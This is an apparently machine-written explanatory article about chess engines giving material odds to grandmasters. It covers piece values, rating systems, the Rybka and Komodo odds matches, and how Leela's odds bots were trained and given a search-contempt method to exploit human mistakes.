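# Chess engines giving material odds to strong human players, and what this implies for an AI with fewer resources than humanity

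## What are material odds, and how is a handicap measured?

In chess, material odds are a handicap in which the stronger side, the odds-giver, starts the game with one or more pieces missing. The other side, the odds-receiver, starts with a full set. People gave each other odds for centuries, but today the odds-giver is usually an engine, a program that chooses moves, typically by searching ahead and evaluating the positions it reaches. The best engines are so strong that a grandmaster has no real chance against them on equal terms, so a close game requires a handicap. The most successful odds-givers are versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, that its developers adapted to play with pieces missing. These Leela odds bots play anyone who challenges them on Lichess, a free chess site, and had played more than a million games by December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela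 Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

Odds games set skill against resources, and both can be measured, which is why they interest people who think about artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether the results carry over to a conflict between humanity and a more capable AI that starts with fewer resources.

### The pieces and their textbook values

Each player has a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop. Rooks move any distance along rows and columns, bishops along diagonals, and the queen along all of these. The knight moves in a short L shape and can jump over other pieces. Pawns advance slowly, but one that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, almost always a queen, so even a small surplus of pawns can eventually decide a game.

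Textbooks measure the value of pieces in pawns. A knight or a bishop is worth 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. The king is not given a value because losing it loses the game. Each side therefore starts with 39 points, and a player without a knight has given up about 8% of them, without a rook 13%, and without the queen 23%. These values are a rule of thumb. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds bots on home computers, argues in Leela Chess Zero's account of the Jerusalem event that they are endgame values and do not fit a piece missing from the first move.

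### From a pawn to a queen

Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8, counted from White's side). White's knights start on b1 and g1, the queen on d1, the rooks on a1 and h1. White always moves first, so an odds-giver who plays Black has a small extra handicap, traditionally called "and move".

| Odds | How the game starts | Textbook points given up |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | Odds-giver has no f-pawn | 1 |
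| Pawn and move | The same, with the odds-giver playing Black | 1, plus the first move |
| Pawn and two moves | The same, and White makes two moves before Black replies | 1, plus two moves |
| Rook for knight | Odds-giver has one rook fewer, odds-receiver one knight fewer | 2 |
| Knight | Odds-giver has one knight | 3 |
| Rook | Odds-giver has one rook | 5 |
| Queen for knight | Odds-giver has no queen, odds-receiver one knight fewer | 6 |
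| Two knights | Odds-giver has no knights | 6 |
| Rook and knight | Odds-giver has one rook and one knight | 8 |
| Queen | Odds-giver has no queen | 9 |

Custom determines which piece is removed. For pawn odds it is the f-pawn, because removing any other pawn opens a line for a rook, a bishop or the queen, which partly offsets the handicap. For rook odds it is the a-rook, so the odds-giver can still castle on the other side (castling is a special move that brings the king to safety beside a rook). Knight matches often alternate between the b-knight and the g-knight, which is slightly easier to do without. Bishop odds were historically rare because the two bishops move on squares of different colours, so losing one distorts the game. An engine giving piece odds normally plays White, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on LiChess* (2026) notes in announcing a prize for beating the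 queen-for-knight bot.

Playing at odds was common in the 18th and early 19th centuries. François-André Philidor (1726–1795) played the vast majority of his games at odds, and about 15% of the known games of the American master Paul Morphy are odds games. Howard Staunton's *The Chess-Player's Companion* (1849) devotes just over 300 of its 510 pages to them. Odds were common because people played chess for money, there was no major tournament until 1851, and masters had to give amateurs a reasonable chance of winning to keep them betting. Handicaps also served as the first rating system, in which a "rook player" was someone who needed the odds of a rook to compete with a master.

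The custom then faded, partly because chess clocks offered another way to even up a game, by giving the stronger player less time. The Soviet Union also supported its masters and expected them to be cultural icons rather than hustlers. Chess writers came to analyse games in terms of best play by both sides, which made starting from a lost position seem slightly distasteful. As late as 2001, the former world champion Garry Kasparov gave two pawns a game to Terence Chapman, a master-strength London businessman, and won the match 2½–1½. But serious odds play is now mainly between people and computers.

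### Ratings

Counting missing pieces gives one side of the scale. For the other, skill, chess has the Elo rating, a number for playing strength in which the gap between two players predicts their average score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If a player rated 2200 faces one rated 2000, *d* is 200, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points, perhaps with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the weaker player's expected score for the same gap as 0.240. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a printed table in its rating regulations, which the formula closely approximates. For a gap of 400 points, the table gives 0.92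 and the formula 0.91.

A player's rating changes when their score differs from the expected score. If the 2000 player wins that game, they score 0.76 more than expected. FIDE multiplies this difference by a factor (20 for most established players below 2400, 10 above), so the winner gains about 15 points.

A performance rating is calculated in the opposite direction, from score to rating. It is the rating that would have predicted a player's score against given opponents. For example, if someone scores 7½ in ten games against opponents who average 2000, that 75% score corresponds to a gap of 193 points in FIDE's table, so the performance rating is 2193. A perfect score gives a poor estimate of strength because ten wins out of ten are consistent with any sufficiently large gap, and FIDE sets the gap at 800 points by convention.

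The rating formula also works for games with unequal material. In Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela played without a rook and scored 22 points out of 31 against players whose ratings averaged 2166. That score of 71% corresponds to a rating gap of 155 points, which gives the performance rating of 2321 that the Leela Chess Zero project reported. This rating is for Leela playing without a rook.

The break-even rating is the rating at which a human scores 50% against the engine at a given handicap and time control. Suppose an engine plays thousands of fast games without its queen, scoring 64% against people rated around 2200 and 36% against people rated around 2400. Its break-even rating at queen odds is then about 2300. A higher break-even rating would mean the engine is stronger at giving odds. If scores followed the Elo curve exactly, an engine's performance rating would be the same against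 all opponents and would equal its break-even rating. In odds games, scores follow the curve only loosely. Kaufman finds that the bots' performance tends to rise with the strength of the opposition, so results against weak players don't reliably show where strong players break even.

Handicaps given by human players can be measured the same way. In 2024 Kaufman estimated what rating a player would need to have an even chance against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, in games of ten minutes plus ten seconds a move, with Carlsen's rating rounded to 2900. His estimates ranged from 2600 at pawn odds, through 2200 at knight odds and 2000 at rook odds, to 1400 at queen odds with Carlsen playing Black. These are one expert's estimates, and most are not based on matches, but they allow a comparison between human and engine performance at odds.

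### Three rating scales

A rating measures a player's strength only relative to others in the same pool. FIDE calls its own scale arbitrary, since adding 300 points to everyone in a pool would not change any prediction. Three pools matter for odds games, and they differ in the mathematics of their ratings and in who plays.

FIDE uses the Elo system and rates games at organised events. It computes a newcomer's first rating from results against rated opponents plus two imaginary draws with 1800-rated players, caps it at 2200, and lists nobody below 1400. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Everyone there starts at 1500, and the median stays close to that, according to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*. Chess.com, the other big playing site, uses an earlier version of Glicko, and new members pick a skill level that sets their starting rating, according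 to its help page *How do ratings work on Chess.com?* A rating of 2000 therefore means something different in each system. Lichess acknowledges that its ratings are often higher than those of FIDE or Chess.com for the same person and rejects any direct comparison.

Both sites also keep separate ratings for different speeds of play, since fast and slow chess draw on different skills. Players rated 2400 in Lichess blitz and 2400 by FIDE can be of quite different strength, so a claim that "a 2400 breaks even at rook odds" is incomplete without the rating scale and the time control.

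### Clocks and titles

A time control is the thinking time allowed. The notation 3'+2" means that each player has three minutes for the whole game plus an increment of two seconds for each move made. The classes, from fast to slow, are bullet, blitz, rapid and classical, though sources set the boundaries differently. Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions* classifies a game by its starting time plus forty times the increment. A total under three minutes is bullet, under eight is blitz, under twenty-five is rapid, and anything longer is classical. By that rule, 3'+2" is blitz, at 4 minutes 20 seconds, and 15'+10" is rapid, at 21 minutes 40 seconds.

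FIDE's time limits for each category are longer than Lichess's. *Appendix A. Rapid Chess* defines rapid as more than ten minutes and less than sixty per player, counting the base time plus sixty times the increment. A game of thirty minutes a side without increment is therefore classical on Lichess but rapid for FIDE. To count towards a FIDE classical rating, a game must allow each player a minimum time that depends on the players' ratings: an hour if both are below 1800, an hour and a half if either is 1800 or higher, and two hours if either is 2400 or higher. Over sixty moves, 90'+30" gives exactly two hours. For 2026, FIDE also lets approved major events count games at 45'+30". The time control matters a lot in odds games, because an engine needs only seconds to play well, while a person uses extra minutes to catch mistakes.

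FIDE (2023) awards the title of FIDE master (FM) for reaching a rating of 2300. An international master (IM) needs 2400 and a grandmaster (GM) 2500. Both normally also need "norms", which are tournament results with a performance rating of at least 2450 for the IM title and 2600 for the GM title, against suitably strong opposition, in events that add up to at least 27 games. Players can also earn titles directly in a few championships. Titles are for life, so a grandmaster who qualified thirty years ago may now play at 2350. When reading match results, a player's rating is therefore a better guide to strength than their title.

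### Objectively lost

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position has a fixed result under perfect play: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A position is objectively lost for one side if that side cannot avoid losing against perfect play.

A player who starts a knight down is in a losing position before the first move. The full game is too large to solve by brute calculation, so this is a judgement, not a proof, but engine analysis and long experience leave little doubt. The result is less clear when only a pawn is missing. By the textbook piece values, the odds-receiver starts with a modest edge of 39 points to 36, which matters more as pieces are traded. If the players trade queens, rooks, bishops and a pair of knights, the odds-receiver has a knight and eight pawns against eight pawns, or 11 points to 8. The knight can then attack pawns that only the king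 and other pawns can defend, and sooner or later one of the odds-receiver's own pawns gets through and becomes a queen.

The player receiving odds does not have to play perfectly. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, complained in 1889 that students who take odds can make many mistakes without losing, even though any one of those mistakes would lose a game on even terms. A more valuable extra piece leaves room for more mistakes.

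Even the strongest possible engine would therefore lose every game at knight odds against perfect play. When an engine that starts a knight or a queen down wins or draws, its opponent must have given back the whole advantage, either in one blunder or through a series of smaller mistakes.

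## How far did ordinary engines get at odds?

The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov, a former FIDE champion, beat Fritz. A year later the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a six-game match to Deep Fritz without winning a game. From 2007 the teams behind the commercial engines Rybka and, later, Komodo arranged a long series of odds matches with grandmasters.

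The developers of both engines built them to find the best move in any position against the best defence, not to play at odds. For handicap games they changed little beyond a few settings and a small book of prepared openings. Larry Kaufman, who was involved in most of these matches, worked on Rybka's evaluation function, the part of an engine that scores a position, and later co-wrote Komodo. In *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match*, Kaufman (2008) says that when he joined the Rybka team at the start of 2007, he wanted the engine to give pawn and move successfully to a grandmaster in a serious match.

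In the table, the engine's score comes first. Komodo Dragon is a later Komodo that uses a small neural network to evaluate positions.

| Date | Engine and opponent | Handicap | Time control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Rybka – Jaan Ehlvest | A different pawn each game, Rybka White | 45'+10" | 5½–2½ |
| August 2007 | Rybka – Joel Benjamin | A different pawn each game, alternating colours | 60'+30" | 4½–3½ |
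| January 2008 | Rybka – Benjamin | Draws count as wins for Benjamin, who is always White | 90'+30" | 6–2 |
| March 2008 | Rybka – Roman Dzindzichashvili | A different pawn each game, Rybka Black | 45'+10" | 4–4 |
| July 2008 | Rybka – Dzindzichashvili | Pawn and move | 30'+20" | 2½–1½ |
| September 2008 | Rybka – Vadim Milov | First move only (2 games) | 90'+30" | 1½–½ |
| | | Pawn and move (2 games) | 90'+30" | ½–1½ |
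| | | Rook for knight (4 games) | 90'+30" | 1½–2½ |
| January 2016 | Komodo – Hikaru Nakamura | Pawn and move, pawn, rook for knight (1 game each) | 45'+15" | 1½–1½ |
| | | Four moves (1 game) | 45'+15" | 1–0 |
| April 2020 | Komodo – David Smerdon | Knight | 15'+10" | 1–5 |
| November 2020 | Komodo Dragon – Nakamura | Two pawns | 15 minutes | 6½–1½ |
| July 2021 | Komodo Dragon – Anthony Wirig | Knight | 15'+10" | 3–6 |
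| Late 2021 | Komodo Dragon – Eugene Perelshteyn | Knight | 15'+10" | 2–4 |
| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon – Ben Finegold | Knight | 15'+10" | 2–4 |

### Rybka and the missing pawn

The first matches used the smallest material handicap, a single pawn. Against Ehlvest, Rybka played White and started each of the eight games without a different pawn. Benjamin, a three-time US champion who had been the chess consultant for IBM's Deep Blue, got better terms. According to Chess Daily News' *Man and pawn odd versus Rybka*, he received $200 for every point he scored and a slower time control, and Rybka played Black in half the games, including the one without its f-pawn. Rybka still won, and Kaufman notes that the score would have been 5–3 if it had included the replay of a game his team forfeited over an invalid setting. In January 2008 Benjamin tried a handicap that removed no material, with a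 time control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, according to the game record annotated by Utzinger. He drew two games and lost six.

Dzindzichashvili, once among the world's top ten, held Rybka to 4–4 in March 2008. In July they played four games at pawn and move, the handicap Kaufman had been aiming for. Rybka won one and drew three, but its position was rarely good. In the third game Dzindzichashvili's advantage grew from about one pawn to two. He then waited a move too long to make the pawn advance that would have won, ran short of time and offered a draw. Kaufman later had Rybka play out the final position at three seconds a move, and Dzindzichashvili's side won. Dzindzichashvili lost the second game after a simple blunder in time pressure. Kaufman concedes that a standard tournament time limit might have changed the result.

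Seven weeks later he got to test that against Milov, who was rated 2705 and ranked 28th in the world. Milov had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, which counts as a classical game for a grandmaster under FIDE's present rules. This is the only material-odds match in the table with that much time, and the only one below knight odds that the engine lost. Milov was also Rybka's strongest opponent up to then, so we can't attribute the loss to the slower clock alone.

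Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, used games between engines to guess what each handicap was worth in rating points against a 2700 player: about 50 for the first move, 450 for rook for knight and 500 for pawn and move. The average over the eight games was 363 points. Adding this to Milov's 2705 gives 3068, and because Rybka scored slightly under half, its performance rating was about 3025. The handicap values are rough because Kaufman had little data at slow time limits and extrapolated from fast games. Subtracting them from 3025 puts Rybka at roughly 2525 at pawn and move and 2575 at rook for knight, which is ordinary grandmaster strength and well below Milov's. Rybka scored 2 points out of 6 against him at those two handicaps.

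In June 2008 Rybka gave knight odds to John Meyer, a FIDE master, and lost all four games. The next month it gave him pawn and three moves, a much larger handicap than pawn and move, and won 3–1.

### Komodo and the missing knight

Eight years later, Komodo faced Nakamura, then sixth in the world at 2787. The first game, at pawn and move, was a draw, although Komodo's evaluation of its own position rose from 1.5 pawns behind at the start to 0.85 ahead at the end, according to ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016). The other two games with material handicaps were also draws. Komodo won only the fourth game, in which both sides had all their pieces but Nakamura began with three free moves already on the board and the next move also his, according to the game record posted in lucasart's *Nakamura vs. Komodo* (2016).

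By November 2020 the engine could give Nakamura two pawns and not lose any of eight fifteen-minute games. It still did worse when it gave a knight, even against much weaker grandmasters.

Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster rated about 2500, played Komodo at knight odds in April 2020. In *Komodo vs Smerdon*, he lists some forecasters who expected him not to manage even a draw and others who backed him to win, as well as Kaufman, who predicted that Smerdon would win 4–2. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that Smerdon's own view was that "a knight is a knight". Smerdon lost the first game after blundering the extra piece back in the opening, as he recounts in *Knight Slays Dragon*, but won the next five.

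Wirig, Perelshteyn and Finegold each took two thirds of the points in their matches against Komodo Dragon. Wirig scored 6 out of 9, and the other two each scored 4 out of 6. Finegold has the lowest classical rating of the three, but in the forum thread *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (2024), Kaufman said he thought they were about equal in rapid chess. He took the identical scores as a sign that odds results follow normal rapid strength.

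Dragon's combined record was three wins, eight draws and ten losses, or 7 points out of 21. In the Elo formula, an expected score of one third means 10^(−d/400) = 2, so the rating difference *d* is about −120. Dragon without a knight therefore performed about 120 points below these grandmasters. Marcogio9 (2024), writing for the Leela project in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, calls this the best result any engine had achieved against grandmasters in official knight-odds matches at 15'+10". Komodo had generally done well at similar speeds against players below 2300, so its break-even rating at knight odds in rapid was somewhere between 2300 and the grandmasters' level.

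Engines have improved at knight odds since 2008. Rybka lost every game at those odds to a FIDE master, while Dragon drew or won more than half its games against grandmasters. Still, all four grandmasters who received knight odds from Komodo or Dragon won their matches, even with only 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

### The best reply to every move

The engines were good enough at chess. Their trouble at knight odds came from how they chose between moves.

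Once an ordinary engine has evaluated the positions at the end of its search, it works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. The value of a move is therefore the worst outcome that any reply can force:

engine's value of a move = the minimum, over all replies, of the value after that reply

Programmers call this minimax. Against an equally strong opponent it is exactly right, since an opponent of that strength will usually find the worst reply. It is less suitable against a person, who finds the best reply only some of the time. What matters then is an average:

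practical value of a move = the sum, over all replies, of (chance that this opponent plays the reply) × (expected score after it)

The two formulas often agree, because a good move is usually good against any opponent. They disagree when a move has one strong reply that is hard to see, because minimax scores the move as if the opponent will find that reply, however unlikely that is.

An engine that starts a knight down is objectively lost, but because it can't calculate to the end of the game, it still scores some moves above others and plays the one with the smallest deficit. That move is often solid and sensible, but it may allow an even exchange of pieces, which leaves the engine's evaluation about the same while making the human's task much simpler. Kaufman observed in 2008 that a strong player can win at knight odds just by trading pieces, which is not the case at pawn and move. An evaluation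 that ignores how difficult the game is for a person does little to steer the engine away from these trades.

Rybka's games had already shown a related fault. Kaufman reports that when Rybka was behind in material, it often tried to close the position, so that the pawns blocked one another and the pieces had few ways through. A blocked position makes a draw more likely, which an engine scores as an improvement when it evaluates its position as losing. But it also gives a human opponent fewer tactical problems to solve. In the pawn-and-move game that Milov won, the position closed early. He calmly built an attack on the side where he had the extra pawn, while Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late to create threats of its own.

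Kaufman's teams knew about the problem and tried to reduce it with contempt, a setting that makes an engine assume its opponent is weaker than itself. For the July 2008 match, Kaufman set it to 60 hundredths of a pawn so that Dzindzichashvili couldn't easily escape with a draw after losing most of his advantage. After the Milov match, he thought he should have set it higher, which might have prevented some of the blocking moves. For Smerdon, Kaufman (2020) planned on a value between 100 and 250. He also ran Komodo in a mode based on Monte Carlo tree search because it seemed to score better against humans at odds. This mode averages over many lines of play, whereas minimax keeps only the best one for each side. Smerdon still won five games. Kaufman was still working on the problem in June 2021. *Komodo Dragon vs IM Andras Toth knight odds match* (Blass, 2021) quotes him as saying he was more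 interested in how the engine should play a piece down than in how the human should play a piece up.

Using a neural network didn't solve this by itself. Leela's ordinary networks estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss, so when every move looks like a certain loss, the engine has almost no basis for choosing between them. During the Smerdon match, a contributor to Kaufman's thread *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match* (2020) said this made Leela give pieces away, and called it a "pathological side-effect". Another doubted that Leela's later networks did it more than the earlier ones. According to a remark on Smerdon's blog, the newer networks were much weaker at odds than other engines, and one theory was that early ones had done well because they hadn't yet learned what a knight was worth. These are impressions from practice games, and nobody in the exchange offers a measurement.

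### Kaissa gives up a rook

The classic illustration of the problem is older than any of these matches and had nothing to do with odds. In 1977, at the second world computer chess championship in Toronto, the Soviet program Kaissa played Black against Duchess, from Duke University. After White's 34th move the position was:

- White: king g1, queen a8, rook c1, bishops b5 and e3, pawns a2, b2, d4, f2, g4 and h3.
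- Black: king g8, queen d6, rook e7, bishop f6, knight d5, pawns b6, e4, f7, g6 and h7.

By the textbook values White had 26 points and Black 25, so Kaissa, playing Black, was only a pawn behind. But White's queen on a8 was giving check along the back row. Black had four legal moves, two of which blocked the check with the queen, where White could take it without losing anything in return. The natural move was 34...Kg7, which moves the king out of check (the dots mark a Black move, and K, Q, R and B stand for king, queen, rook and bishop). Kaissa instead played 34...Re8, which blocks the check with the rook and loses it at once, and went on to lose the game.

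None of the spectators understood the move. Afterwards the programmers entered 34...Kg7 to see what was wrong with it, and the program produced a forced checkmate beginning with a queen sacrifice. In the notation below, x means a capture, + means check and # means checkmate.

1. 35.Qf8+. The queen moves next to the king. It covers g8 and h8, and h6 is also out of reach, so the king has to capture: 35...Kxf8.
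2. 36.Bh6+. The bishop checks from h6. The king can't go to e8, which the other bishop covers from b5. Black can block with 36...Bg7 or play 36...Kg8.
3. 37.Rc8+. After 36...Bg7 the rook checks along the back row, and Black can only put a piece in the way. The longest defence is 37...Qd8.
4. 38.Rxd8+ Re8 39.Rxe8#. The b5 bishop protects the rook on e8, so the king can't take it, and the rook covers both e7 and g8.

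Black's other choices don't help. If Black blocks with the rook on move 37, White takes it and mates a move sooner. If the king goes to g8 on move 36, the same rook check follows. The bishop on h6 keeps the king off f8 and g7, and White mates on move 39 whichever piece Black blocks with first. The line is sound, and 34...Kg7 loses in five more White moves against perfect play.

Minimax ranks any forced mate below any loss of material, so it chooses 34...Re8. A practical player would also consider how likely White is to overlook the mate after 34...Kg7, which a whole room of spectators had missed. Suppose, for illustration, that Black would score 2% on average when a rook down after 34...Re8, and 40% after 34...Kg7 if White misses the mate. Then 34...Kg7 is better whenever the chance of White missing it is above 0.02/0.40, or one in twenty.

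Uri Blass raised the position again in 2024 on a computer-chess forum, in Kaufman's thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, after somebody asked why odds matches used Leela and not Komodo or Stockfish, another leading engine. He found that Komodo Dragon still plays 34...Re8, even in its Monte Carlo mode. He believed that Leela's knight-odds bot would find 34...Kg7, but didn't report a test. He also thought the practical gain would be small against a strong grandmaster with ten minutes, who would probably see the mate. Against weaker players it should be larger, which may be relevant to the games an amateur won at queen odds against Stockfish, also an ordinary engine.

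### Rock, paper, scissors

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between the two ways of choosing a move, which is a standard idea in game theory. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time will, in the long run, win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third, whatever the opponent throws. Game theorists call this strategy unexploitable because no opponent can beat it in the long run.

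The random player can't gain anything either. If the opponent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, random play still averages zero. Always throwing paper would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, a net gain of one win every four rounds. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. A player has to depart from the safe strategy to exploit someone's habits, and that makes the player exploitable too.

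Chess differs from this in one way that matters for the match results. A perfect chess player does profit from mistakes, because a mistake changes the position and good play then keeps the gain. Rybka and Komodo won their odds games like this, by playing soundly and waiting for the human to go wrong. What such a player doesn't do is steer towards positions where this particular opponent is likely to go wrong. (Real engines aren't unexploitable either, as Milov showed by keeping the tactics simple and letting Rybka block the board.)

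Safe play is also worth less when a game starts from a lost position. In an even position, minimax play guarantees at least a draw if the calculation is right, and a tempting but unsound move risks losing. In an objectively lost position, every move guarantees the same score, zero, so the moves differ only in how likely the opponent is to go wrong after them. An engine a knight down therefore has good reason to gamble on a mistake, which minimax never does.

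The Lichess article describes an odds game in which Leela avoided a trade of pieces by retreating its knight to a worse square. An opponent of Leela's own strength would probably have punished the retreat, but against humans such a move often helps later. How much risk an engine should take depends on its opponent. If it expects more mistakes than the opponent makes, it makes itself easier to beat and gains nothing. Once the human has given back the extra piece, the engine also risks losing a game it could have drawn.

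## How were Leela's odds bots made to win from lost positions?

To gamble well on an opponent's mistakes, an engine needs to estimate which mistakes are likely. The developers of Leela's odds bots added this estimate in three stages, changing how Leela scores positions in 2023, retraining its net in 2024, and changing its search in early 2025.

### A net and a search

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess in 2017 by playing millions of games against itself. Leela's neural net produces two outputs for each position. One is the policy, a probability for each legal move that reflects how promising the move looks before any calculation. The other is an estimate of the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. These distinguish a position that each side wins half the time from one that always ends in a draw, though both have an expected score of 50%. Leela Chess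 Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes a long, dull game that the net rated a dead draw almost from the start.

The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one node at a time. On each pass it starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The net evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move on the path. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives the rule for choosing which move to follow at each step, which AlphaZero also used. Programmers call it PUCT. In a position *s*, the search follows the move *a* with the highest sum Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

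U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(all visits to moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the move's average result so far for the side to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the net's policy gives the move, N is the number of visits the move has had, and c is a constant. U is therefore a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P or few visits.

Suppose the moves from a position have had 100 visits in total, and c is 2. The natural move has a policy of 0.60, 70 visits and an average of 0.10. Its bonus is 2 × 0.60 × 10/71, or 0.17, so its sum is 0.27. An odd-looking move has a policy of 0.05, two visits and an average of 0.15. Its bonus is 2 × 0.05 × 10/3, or 0.33, and its sum is 0.48, so it gets the next visit. If it keeps doing well, the search will keep returning to it. When the node budget runs out, Leela normally plays the move with the most visits.

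The values in the search tree are averages, but a long search approaches minimax. At the opponent's turns, the search eventually tries every reply, and it visits the best one so often that this reply dominates the average.

### Contempt

The Leela developers first tried to adapt the engine to odds without retraining the net or changing the search. In July 2023 they released a version with contempt. Rybka's contempt was set in hundredths of a pawn, but Leela's is set as a rating gap. The user enters a playing strength and the gap between the players, and Leela adjusts the net's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss to match.

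Say Leela is a knight down and must decide whether to trade queens. Between equal engines, its expected score might be 0.3% after the trade and 2% without it. The position looks lost either way, and the difference is too small to guide the search much. For a game against a far weaker player, the rescaled figures might be 4% and 25%, because the net was less certain of the second result to begin with. (I.e. the size of the gap is what matters here; the numbers are invented.)

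For knight odds, Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* suggests a playing strength of 2700 and a contempt of 250, which describes a 2700 player facing one rated 2450. The project put a bot called LeelaKnightOdds on Lichess in November 2023 (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). Its settings were 3700 and 1000 in December, according to Kaufman's *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* (2023), and 3300 and 450 by February 2024, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Subtracting the contempt from the strength gives an imagined opponent rated 2700 in December and 2850 in February, so the developers were preparing Leela for stronger players than at first.

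The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler thought contempt worked very well in odds games, where he considers the best moves much less important than creating and keeping tension. He adds that a player who is already a piece down often has to accept an even worse position, for example by giving up a couple of pawns, to get winning chances.

But contempt left the policy unchanged, so the net still proposed moves as if for an even game, and the developers recommended searching at least 10,000 nodes to correct for this. The net also had little experience of positions with missing pieces. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were removed, and that the net seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and so neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence.

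### Nets trained on odds games

In 2024 volunteers began to train nets specifically for odds. They worked in three steps:

1. Start from a strong existing Leela net.
2. Have a Leela net, sometimes with contempt, play a large number of games with pieces missing against a human-like net, always with Leela on the same side.
3. Continue training the first net on these games.

In Kaufman's thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Lucario6607, one of the trainers, explains that the sides never switch because the net learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. Its policy for Leela's side favours moves that worked when a piece down, and its policy for the opponent's side predicts what a person would play. Its predictions of win, draw and loss come from the actual results of games against a fallible opponent, so Leela no longer needed contempt to tell difficult positions from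 easy ones.

The first human-like opponents included Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, nets trained on human games and numbered by the ratings of the players they imitate. Later the group trained some human-like opponents of its own. Lucario6607 says the trainers used about 100,000 games per odds net at first and later more than 400,000, while Kaufman gives a range of 100,000 to 400,000 or 500,000. The odds nets need only about a hundredth of the 44 million games AlphaZero needed, because they start from a net that already plays superb chess. Kaufman thinks that starting from scratch would take millions of games, though it might eventually produce stronger nets.

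Marcogio9 reported that the new knight-odds net replaced the old configuration in LeelaKnightOdds at the end of October 2024. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches to show the improvement. The bot lost to David Navara in March 2024 using contempt alone, then in December, using the odds net, beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating. With a better policy, Leela also needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves, so one graphics card could run more games at once, and handicaps of several pieces became practical.

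The net was always trained with White as the stronger side, so when Leela gives odds as Black, a special version of the program has to swap the colours before it passes the position to the net.

### Why longer searches made Leela worse

The odds nets still used PUCT search, and more search eventually made them weaker. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, says each handicap had an optimum number of nodes. Beyond that number, more search "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", and Leela picks whichever move would last longest against an engine like Stockfish.

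This happens because of the bonus U. Suppose Leela considers a trap that has only one good reply, and the net, having learned to predict human replies, gives that reply a low probability. In a short search the reply gets few visits, so the trap scores well. In a longer search the bonus for the reply grows until the search tries it, finds that it wins for the opponent, and sends most later visits there. The trap's average score then falls sharply, and Leela plays something safer, even though a human might have fallen for the trap.

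The developers' remedy was to stop the search early. Joshi gives the limits as about 800 nodes per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The limits are lower for larger handicaps, probably because the opponents who have an even game at queen odds are weaker, so the search surpasses what they can calculate after fewer nodes. Twenty thousand nodes took about one second. A forum member said that Leela's match with Benjamin, played at a classical time control, should be called knight plus 1-to-100 time odds, but Kaufman replied that more time would have hurt Leela.

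The right node limit was also hard to find. Kaufman's team tested against engines that imitate grandmasters playing fast games, and 15,000 nodes did best. They set the limit at 20,000 because too many nodes seemed safer than too few. After a poor first day against Benjamin, who had an hour per game and could see more than the imagined opponent, they raised it to 30,000. Results against strong players then improved in fast games too, even though 15,000 had done best in the tests, and Kaufman couldn't explain why.

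Blass objected in the same thread that a search must be wrong if it rates a practically winning position as lost when it looks deeper. He thought the search should assign probabilities to the opponent's moves and calculate the expected result from them. Kaufman agreed but said that nobody had found a better search for odds games yet. Later that day another member linked to code that somebody had just written.

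### Search contempt

The code was the work of Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher. His method, search contempt, leaves Leela's own side of the search as it was and limits how much the imagined opponent can learn. It adds one number, the search-contempt node limit, written N_scl:

1. In the current position, and wherever else it is Leela's turn, the search uses PUCT throughout.
2. Where it is the opponent's turn, the search also uses PUCT until that position has had N_scl visits.
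3. At that point it stores the number of visits each reply has had. These frozen counts, N_scl(s,a), never change again during the search.
4. On every later visit to the position, it picks a reply at random, and the chance of picking reply *a* is N_scl(s,a) / N_scl.
5. Below each reply the tree keeps growing, so Leela's answers continue to improve.

Each opponent position has its own count, so the search may have frozen the replies near the top of the tree while positions further down are still under the limit. If N_scl is infinite, the search never freezes replies and the method is ordinary PUCT.

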